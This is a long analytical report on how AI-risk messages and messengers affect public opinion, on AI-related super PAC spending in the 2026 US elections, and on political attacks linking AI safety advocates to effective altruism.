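The largest study is Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described the harm it does now, or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more throughout.

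Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the complaint, common among critics on the left, that extinction talk distracts from harms AI already causes. But experiments on individuals can't test one version of the complaint, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks into separate claims that extinction talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and helps companies steer public debate toward the future. The paper answers that companies in most industries lobby to regulate themselves, so extinction talk may not be the cause. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result counts against distraction in individual minds, but notes that it leaves open where regulators and funders direct their attention. For example, a senator who cares about both dangers can hold only a limited number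 of hearings, so hearings on one may still displace hearings on the other.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. They took published articles about chatbots and recommendation systems and made two versions of each, one using human terms, such as saying that models "think", and one using neutral language. Between January and May 2026 they paid Americans to read seven or eight pages of this material and asked for their views before and after. After removing people who did poorly on a comprehension test, they had 815 participants. The human terms made little or no difference to views on matters such as losing control of AI or who is responsible when it causes harm.

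Hou and colleagues had a fifth group read "Doomsday", a packet of articles about AI's catastrophic risks, to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind. The views of the 97 people in that group shifted substantially, so the content of a warning changed views where its style didn't. But these people earned $16.50 for finishing the packet, and most people who come across such an article can scroll past it.

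The third study took place at a public lecture at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who responded both before and after the talk. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

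The mean estimate rose much less than the median, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 (61%) gave the same answer twice. The median rose more because people picked one of seven ranges and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median could only move from one midpoint to another, so a few people near the middle of the group switching from "40 to 60%" to "60 to 80%" were enough to raise it by 20 points.

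People who had heard less about the argument raised their estimates more, on average. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average increase of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average increase was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

The study had no control group, its speaker was one of its authors, and people who have just heard a persuasive talk may feel they should agree with it. Even before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. The event is an even weaker test of the messenger. Soares shifted newcomers' views even though he leads one of the field's oldest organizations and delivers its bleakest message, but anyone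 put off by him or by the book's title could have stayed at home.

These studies conflict with Seismic's result less than they first appear to, because Seismic measured which messages people prefer, while the others measured how messages affect people who have already read or heard them. A warning about extinction can be unappealing and still be persuasive. If so, the difficulty is getting people's attention, which AI safety groups buy when they sponsor a popular creator's video.

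### Changing only the speaker

Field's survey of 111 AI experts on why they disagree about catastrophe also included an experiment. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four readings. Three were an essay by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk, served as a baseline. The experts rated nine statements about AI before and after reading.

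This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the messenger, because the texts differ along with their authors. If Russell's readers had become more worried than Aschenbrenner's, the reason could have been Russell's reputation or his argument. With about 28 people per reading, it could also detect only large differences. Field mentions a related finding from about 100 interviews that Vael Gates conducted with AI researchers in 2022. The researchers preferred material written for people in their own field, but this material mostly came from other researchers and was also more technical and less philosophical, so the finding doesn't separate the effect of the author from that of the content either.

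In an experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy. A story engaged the legislators about as well as expert information did. All the emails came from the same organization, so this was another test of content rather than of the messenger.

Vaccine research offers better evidence on messengers. In 2021 Sophia Pink and colleagues showed nearly 1,500 unvaccinated Republicans a COVID-19 vaccine endorsement from Republican politicians, one from Democratic politicians, or neutral material. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 7% higher than those who saw the Democratic one, and almost 6% higher than the neutral group. Those who saw the Democratic endorsement were also less willing than the others to encourage people they knew to get vaccinated. This result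 is about as close as an experiment has come to measuring the kind of stigma that AI safety advocates worry about.

Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) ran a month of online advertisements about climate change in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included a retired Air Force general and a former Republican congressman. Republicans' belief that climate change is real, harmful and caused by humans rose by several percentage points. The study shows that such a campaign can work, but not how much the speakers contributed, because the advertisements paired new speakers with new arguments.

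Two differences give reason to doubt that these effects would carry over to AI. Vaccines and climate change had already divided the parties, so an endorsement from a Republican showed other Republicans that they could agree without joining the other side. The parties are less divided on AI regulation, going by Annenberg's figures, so a trusted speaker has less resistance to remove. The Republican politicians in the vaccine experiment were also agreeing with Donald Trump, who had endorsed the vaccine, whereas Steve Bannon and Amy Kremer are asking Republicans to want something that Trump's administration has refused.

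Ideology may also affect how people receive scientists' warnings. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites earlier research which found that conservatives trusted scientists less, and that people who trusted the scientists developing AI were more supportive of AI. A conservative may therefore discount Geoffrey Hinton's warning because Hinton is a scientist, or listen to it because he is accusing other scientists. Only an experiment could show which effect is stronger.

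### When the average hides the effect

Such an experiment could easily produce a misleading result. Suppose researchers show 1,200 people the same argument for mandatory testing of frontier models. Half see it attributed to a Berkeley professor and half to a Republican sheriff. Each half contains 200 Republicans, 200 independents and 200 Democrats. The invented figures below give the share who then support testing.

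| Audience | Professor | Sheriff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 40% | 54% | +14 points |
| Independents | 56% | 56% | 0 |
| Democrats | 75% | 64% | −11 points |
| Everyone | 57% | 58% | +1 point |

The overall change of one point is well within the margin of error, which is more than five points here. But the messenger still matters, because the sheriff raised support among Republicans from a minority to a majority while losing some Democrats. That might be worthwhile for a campaign that needs four Republican senators, but the sheriff would be a bad choice in a state legislature that Democrats control.

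Real effects are likely to be smaller than 14 points. To detect a 6-point change among Republicans reliably, researchers would need about 1,100 Republicans for each of two versions, or about 6,600 people in all if a third of the sample is Republican. Most of the AI studies described here were far too small for this.

Even a very large survey of voters would miss Congress, the audience that matters most for effective altruism. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) showed that researchers can run experiments on Congress too. A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. It told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were campaign donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told to expect donors.

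An AI safety group could run the same experiment on itself by asking congressional offices for a meeting about one bill and mentioning a grant from Coefficient Giving in half of its requests. If fewer offices agreed to meet after reading about the grant, that would be direct evidence of a stigma that people have so far supported with anecdotes. But the group would risk annoying offices it needs, and a funder might not want to know the result.

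### Which one to change

The evidence favors changing the frame for the general public. People choose messages about jobs and children over messages about extinction, and few know enough about effective altruism to hold it against anyone. Advocates can still talk about extinction, because it does persuade people once they are listening.

The vaccine experiment is a reason to try new messengers with Republican voters, though the effect would probably be modest. The argument for new messengers in Washington may well be right, but nobody has tested it on the officials whose opinion of effective altruism is supposed to be the problem.

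The case for leading with jobs and children also depends on whether everyday concerns would create demand for "structural measures" against AI's risks in general. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that they would, but Seismic didn't measure this. A researcher could test it by telling half of a sample about a teenager who died after months of talking to a chatbot, then asking everyone whether outside experts should audit frontier developers. If the story didn't increase support for audits, campaigns that lead with children would mostly be building support for laws about children.

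## Political organizations and election spending, 2024 to 2026

AI safety donors tried to influence who was elected to Congress without waiting for experiments on Congress. In the 2026 elections, groups that wanted stricter AI rules spent more on congressional candidates than the AI industry's main political network did. The largest of these groups, whose largest known donor is Anthropic, chose two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, as its public faces.

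### A nonprofit that pays a super PAC

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. It must report its donors' names to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A 501(c)(4) organization, named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby without limit and may do some election work, as long as election work isn't its main purpose. It doesn't have to publish its donors' names.

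Some nonprofits can give money to super PACs. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a nonprofit, the nonprofit gives $1 million to a super PAC, and the super PAC buys a television ad. A voter who looks up the super PAC will find the nonprofit listed as its donor and can't trace the money any further. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) uses the common term "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from.

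### The bipartisan groups

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a 501(c)(4) lobbying group run by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson. In October 2024 ARI and a technology trade group led more than 60 companies and nonprofits in asking Congress to make the government's AI Safety Institute permanent. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI, whose advocacy arm has some donors with ties to effective altruism, does more of its work with conservatives and churches.

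Public First applied the bipartisan approach to elections. Carson started it in late 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Their nonprofit, Public First Action, gives money to three super PACs: Public First, which is nonpartisan; Jobs and Democracy, which is for Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which is for Republicans. Neither partisan PAC has AI in its name, and voters could easily mistake their ads for ordinary party advertising.

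Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026, in two equal gifts. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections. The gifts can still free up other donors' money for elections. Suppose Public First Action wants to spend $20 million on polling, staff and ads about AI policy, and has $10 million from other donors. Without Anthropic, it would need all $10 million for that work and still fall short. If Anthropic pays for the policy work, the nonprofit can send the $10 million to its super PACs.

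### Leading the Future and two newer groups

Public First's founders were responding to Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 to elect candidates who favor light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI money in politics, lists the group's largest donors as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who together gave $25 million. Like Public First, Leading the Future has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

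Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. Fairshake raised far more than it needed, spent heavily against a few of the industry's critics, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. Politicians who saw what happened to those critics had a reason to leave the industry alone. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* points out that few voters cared what Fairshake wanted, because only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, whereas public anger at AI was growing faster than many politicians had expected.

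By April 2026 Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million in donations, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Then the money stopped. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the super PAC received no new donations between July and September. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's own staff, and a spokesman for another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said that Conway regretted giving. (Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, and they clearly enjoyed the story. The figures come from FEC filings.)

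Two newer groups also attacked the industry's candidates. Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance, and Gage lists its backers as employees of AI companies, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. It had nearly $400,000 in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and reported another $1.65 million in October. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together, which announced $4 million in spending. Gage calls both groups "AI populists" because they care less about what the technology might do than about who controls it. They want politicians to be embarrassed to take money from the AI industry.

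### How close the donors are to effective altruism

Public First is an AI safety organization that uses politicians as its messengers. It has looser ties to effective altruism, mostly through money and people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found six other individual donors in early filings, including two Anthropic researchers, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren. The largest donor of the six was Michael Cohen, who studies AI policy at Berkeley and gave $500,000. Transformer describes this group of donors as linked to effective altruism and the Bay Area's AI safety community.

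Anthropic sells AI, so its $40 million is corporate money rather than an effective-altruist grant. But the company has close personal ties to the movement, which became closer in 2025 when Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy, joined it. Public First shares the movement's fear of an AI catastrophe, though that alone isn't a tie to effective altruism. The clearest coordination is with other AI safety advocates, since Carson runs both ARI and Public First. There is no self-identification with effective altruism to report, as neither Carson nor Stewart made a career in the movement and both can introduce themselves as former members of Congress.

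Anthropic's donations raise a different problem for anyone who wants independence from AI companies. Gage lists them under "AI Safety", but the Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic among the "Big AI" donors, who together gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups before the midterms. Both labels fit, because Anthropic supports rules that would bind it, which a company trying only to avoid regulation wouldn't do, but it would also benefit if the lawmakers writing those rules owed their seats partly to its money.

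Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have weaker ties to effective altruism. Some of the tech workers who gave to Guardrails probably belong to the movement, but two educators' unions and a Harris campaign veteran are new allies for AI safety. The two groups' weakness is partisanship, since nine of the ten candidates they opposed in the general election were Republicans. A Republican senator who distrusts effective altruists won't find a group run by Harris's former staff more appealing.

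### The dispute over undisclosed donors

Transformer criticized Public First Action for demanding transparency from AI companies while hiding its own donors. At the time, the nonprofit had given at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic, its only publicly known donor, had barred the use of its money in federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from one or more undisclosed donors. The nonprofit's contributions later grew, and between April and June it gave nearly $10 million to a single super PAC, according to Axios.

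Public First Action said its policy is not to comment on its donors. Its spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, instead criticized its opponents, saying that "anti-regulatory voices" were trying to buy the election. Cohen defended the arrangement, telling Transformer that it "seems pretty standard". Many political groups in Washington do the same. Cohen had given to the super PAC under his own name to counter the industry's election spending.

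Leading the Future's super PAC named all its donors, which made the comparison awkward for Public First. But Leading the Future is opaque in other ways. It funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which doesn't disclose donors, and it took $100,000 from a company that is separate on paper from Perplexity, an AI firm whose government contracts bar it from giving to super PACs. By late October it had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's reporting. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, but the super PACs involved deny wrongdoing.

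Transformer's criticism deserves some weight because it was aimed at its own funder's side. Still, a group can care more about transparency in AI developers' safety records than in political donations without being a hypocrite. Safety records matter because an unsafe model could injure people who never agreed to the risk, while donors' names matter because voters want to know who may expect favors. But secrecy is a poor strategy for a movement already accused of hiding behind other people. The unknown donors may have nothing to do with effective altruism, and because Public First won't name them, hostile writers can assume that they do.

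### One primary in Manhattan

Leading the Future chose to make an example of Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was running for an open House seat in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI developers. He made use of the attention, telling Semafor that his opponents sounded "terrified" of him.

The super PAC spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sledge estimates the two networks' total at $21.3 million, while Fortune (2026) puts overall spending at $27 million. Spending by allied groups may explain some of the gap. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded one such group, Dream NYC. A government accountability group said Dream NYC's ties to the Bores campaign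 were close enough to raise concerns about illegal coordination.

Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, who lost the primary in June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. Lasher also supports AI regulation. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a pause on building data centers. He has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

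Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". The argument for calling it a strategic victory is that Leading the Future wanted to scare other politicians and failed. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that the super PAC was "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the race, but that politicians were no longer especially afraid of it afterward. Both men had an interest in seeing it that way. Still, a politician considering an AI bill could now expect someone to spend at least as much defending them as the industry spent attacking them. Critics of the crypto industry could not expect that in 2024. Bores had also been polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race, so the attacks may have helped make him a serious candidate.

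In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs or the environment. Public First had two former congressmen and an arm called Jobs and Democracy, but Lasher still associated it with Anthropic. Its ties to the AI industry hurt Public First that night, and effective altruism wasn't a factor.

### What the money bought in November

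By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 congressional elections, according to Gage. The industry's side spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had announced plans to spend a little over $5 million combined, so most of the $44.4 million must have come from Public First and its allies. About a third of it went to Bores, who lost.

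Gage took the figures from Transformer's tracker. It pulls new FEC filings every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, so anyone can check it against the originals. A rival tracker run by the writer Molly White counts $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, as Stan reports. The groups' post-election reports to the FEC were due on December 3. Those reports should reveal more about donors than about total spending, because super PACs must report large ad purchases within a day or two in the weeks before an election but can wait until afterward to name late donors.

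Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, more modestly, ran the headline "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation". Gage reports that the industry's network lost all three competitive general-election races it chose, including the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together could say that every candidate they opposed had lost. (Gage scores this as 11 for 11, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were ten losers.)

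But Democrats also gained more than 40 House seats that night and took the Senate. The table covers the general-election candidates named by Gage and in Curi's *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (2026). It leaves out the industry's safe seats.

| Backer | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

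Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose, regardless of who backed them, would have been right 13 times out of 15. The two networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, where the Democrat, supported by Leading the Future, won.

Two races that the wave couldn't have decided are better evidence for the victory claim than the other wins combined. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a San Francisco seat that would have gone to a Democrat anyway. Public First gave $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting him. In Los Angeles, Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, lost to a democratic socialist, Angela Gonzales-Torres, after Guardrails Alliance spent against him. However, Wiener was already well known in San Francisco, and Gomez had nearly lost to another challenger from the left in 2022.

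Neither side put much money where it could have changed control of Congress. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The industry's early wins also came in safe races. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reports that American Mission spent $747,550 on Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, in a primary that was never close. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Backing sure winners can improve a super PAC's record and perhaps earn it some gratitude, but it doesn't change who votes on AI laws.

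Its ads didn't do much to make voters like AI, either. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One ad praised Gober as a "MAGA warrior", while another, from Think Big, told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". The same donors paid for both. If neither ad mentions that its sponsor wants lighter AI rules, the winner has no mandate to loosen them. The same applies to Public First when its ads are about something other than AI.

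Public First's bipartisan plan fared worst on election night. All the Republicans in the table whom it backed lost, except Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Most of the Democrats it backed would have been sympathetic to regulation without its help, and AI safety lacked Republican allies. Republicans were losing for many reasons, so the results don't show that the plan was wrong, but they leave Public First with few new Republican allies in a Congress whose bills will still need President Trump's signature.

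### Was it an AI election?

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A week later Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI ranked last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Results from other surveys fell between these two.

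| Survey | What voters were rating | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers as "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, October | Data centers as the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI as what drove their vote | 1% |

These numbers can all be accurate. NBC let people rate several issues as important, and *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 90% gave that rating to government corruption and 89% to the cost of living. A question about the most important issue allows only one answer, so AI competes with issues such as grocery prices. A voter who chose a candidate because of high prices and also thinks that data centers push up electricity bills would be counted in both NBC's 56% and the 97% who gave TrueDot a different answer.

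NBC's own October poll shows the same gap, with only 3% of voters considering AI data centers the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The AP Voter Poll covered about 80,000 voters, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), but a larger sample only gives a more precise answer to the particular question asked.

TrueDot, whose survey OpenAI paid for, tested the effect of wording by randomly splitting its 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, 33% reported any influence. The first question presupposes some influence, which leads many people to report it.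 OpenAI presumably preferred a low number, but the random split makes the 24-point difference hard to dismiss.

Neither kind of question measures whether AI changed anyone's vote. A lifelong Democrat who tells NBC that AI was crucial would have voted for the Democrat anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. A better test would follow the same people from before a campaign to election day, or compare similar districts where only one had a campaign about AI. Reason mentions a rough comparison of this second kind, in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. But Republicans had also turned against data centers, so those ads may have given voters little reason to prefer the Democrat.

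Most of these surveys also included questions about data centers, alone or together with AI. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose the harms of AI. Cygnal's respondents listed AI companies, health insurers and drug makers among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. A new member of Congress could satisfy many of these voters by making data centers pay for their own power, without asking any company to test a model.

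## Whether attacks on effective altruism reach the new messengers

Leading the Future spent $8 million trying to make an example of Alex Bores. Guilt by association is a cheaper way to discourage an advocate. The attacker ignores the advocate's argument and points to a disreputable donor, employer or friend. This can be fair, because a hidden donor is a good reason to doubt people when listeners have to take their word for something, but not when listeners can check the claim themselves.

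### Subpoenas and "propaganda money"

On August 19, 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company, and Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. Calvin described the visit publicly that October and said OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. One request concerned California's SB 53. Several other nonprofits that had criticized the restructuring also received subpoenas.

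OpenAI was looking for ties to Musk rather than to effective altruism. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode hadn't fully disclosed its funding and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind its critics. Encode denied taking Musk's money. Its closest link to him is the Future of Life Institute, which gave Encode a grant and had received $10 million from Musk a decade earlier.

A subpoena can hurt its target even if nobody believes the accusation behind it, because the target still has to search its files and pay lawyers. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said insurers declined to cover his group after the subpoena. But Encode kept working on SB 53, and Governor Newsom signed it six weeks after the deputy's visit. The subpoenas also embarrassed OpenAI, whose head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

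*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks made the accusation about effective altruism that November, claiming that "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blamed the gap on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". The $1 billion figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried.

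The $1 billion figure is plausible as a rough count of what those donors had spent on AI risk, but much of it paid for technical research and training that the public never sees. Sacks's polling figures also match those in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which put Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%. Americans were about as skeptical as Canadians and the Dutch, though the donors had presumably spent far less in those countries.

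Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg another reason for doubt. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, while the billionaires talk about extinction. If the donors had bought public opinion, it should resemble their own more closely. (Adelstein overstates the difference, since in some polls about as many people worry about losing control of AI as about jobs.)

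### From "hoax" to "effective altruism"

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic two months before his shares vested because he feared that the leading labs were gambling with human survival. Goertzel (2026) reports in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that more than 100 million people read his post within a day. Around the same time, a senior Anthropic researcher estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. Dario Amodei then called for companies to "pace" AI's development, and AI stocks fell sharply.

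President Trump responded on Monday, September 14, in posts quoted in *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). He called the alarm part of a "sick conspiracy", compared it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He told a technology conference by phone that day that "the robots will not be taking over".

Those posts named no particular movement, but within a day the Department of War named effective altruism. The X account of its chief technology officer posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the under secretary who holds that job, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", as Scribner reports.

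The Pentagon had been using the term for months. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by accusing the company of "defective altruism", according to *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026). He also complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm" the military. The department was reusing an insult from a contract dispute against people uninvolved in it.

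Sacks attacked Coxon directly, suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" his resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, makes the charge more carefully. He argues that Coxon was already worried about AI catastrophe before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, and that an effective-altruist network helped him time and publicize his exit. Goertzel also thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". People can plan an announcement and still mean it, and even if Goertzel is right about the publicity, that is little evidence about whether Coxon is right about AI.

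The following week, a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. It was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and also raised abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds. The memo named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the movement's network, but didn't directly attribute those views to him.

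Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had also called for slower development. Amodei was an easier target because he had older ties to effective altruism and had already fallen out with the administration. He has repeatedly said he isn't a member of the movement, and Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that "I don't identify with that terminology". Those denials did little to counter the memo, which cited her marriage to Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former head.

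### What the billions count

Conservative groups supplied the campaign with large numbers. The largest came from the Bull Moose Project, whose figures changed as people repeated them.

| Figure | In the group's own summary | As others repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| $5.9 billion | Everything the donors had "deployed" | $6 billion for "Democrats and left-wing causes" (press release) |
| $37.8 billion | Further public commitments | $40 billion to "manipulate American public opinion" (press release) |
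| $611 million | Political giving | Gifts to candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organizations (New York Post) |
| 99.8% | Share of the $611 million that went to Democrats | Share of donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees that went to Democrats (press release) |

Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* states that $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion is grants from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* lists air-quality sensors in Delhi and campaigns for cage-free eggs among the things such grants pay for. Even the conservative site InfluenceWatch says the recipients tend to be non-partisan. Published figures suggest Coefficient had committed roughly $850 million to AI safety by the end of 2025, a little over a fifth of the $3.9 billion.

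Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, is wrong to describe the whole sum as support for Democrats and left-wing causes. By his own group's count, political giving made up about a tenth of it. Moskovitz gave $135 million of the political money, all to Democrats, so the criticism is fair in his case. But the group also counts donors such as Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who gives heavily to Democrats and is better known for optimism about AI than for fear of it.

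The $37.8 billion is mostly a forecast. It depends on Anthropic's co-founders selling their shares and keeping their promises to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and they could give the money to causes other than AI safety, such as malaria nets. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* cites $1.25 billion from six grantmakers in 2025, which may also include money for other causes. If Coefficient is one of the six, the total includes its large grants for global health.

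The accusers have undisclosed associations too. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. The New York Post's article on the Bull Moose figures quoted Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, without telling readers that the group belongs to Leading the Future's network. Leamer uses guilt by association himself. His *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* calls the campaign for a moratorium "a foreign-policy gift to Beijing".

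### From the movement to its allies

In the Stanford Review that October, Wang applied the method to newer organizations. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, had helped the employees who asked the White House in July to slow AI development. Wang found that one of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy.

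The case against another leader, Steven Adler, is weaker. It rests partly on a job at an institute founded by Jason Crawford, whom Wang calls an effective altruist but who is better known for promoting faster technological progress. The employees' letter acknowledged the help from Encode and Guidelight. Their ties show who helped organize it, but not why so many people at AI companies were willing to sign.

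Wang's attack also extended to Jay Obernolte, a Republican legislator from California who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate advanced AI. Anthropic ranks first on a list of contributors to his campaign. Such lists combine donations from company committees and from individual employees, so the ranking doesn't mean the company itself donated.

The Bull Moose Project attributed bills modeled on SB 53 in Utah, Florida and three other states to "the EA network". If that includes Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, the accusation extends to a Republican who used to work at Google. His bill failed, but the White House opposed it directly, which would have carried weight without any mention of effective altruism.

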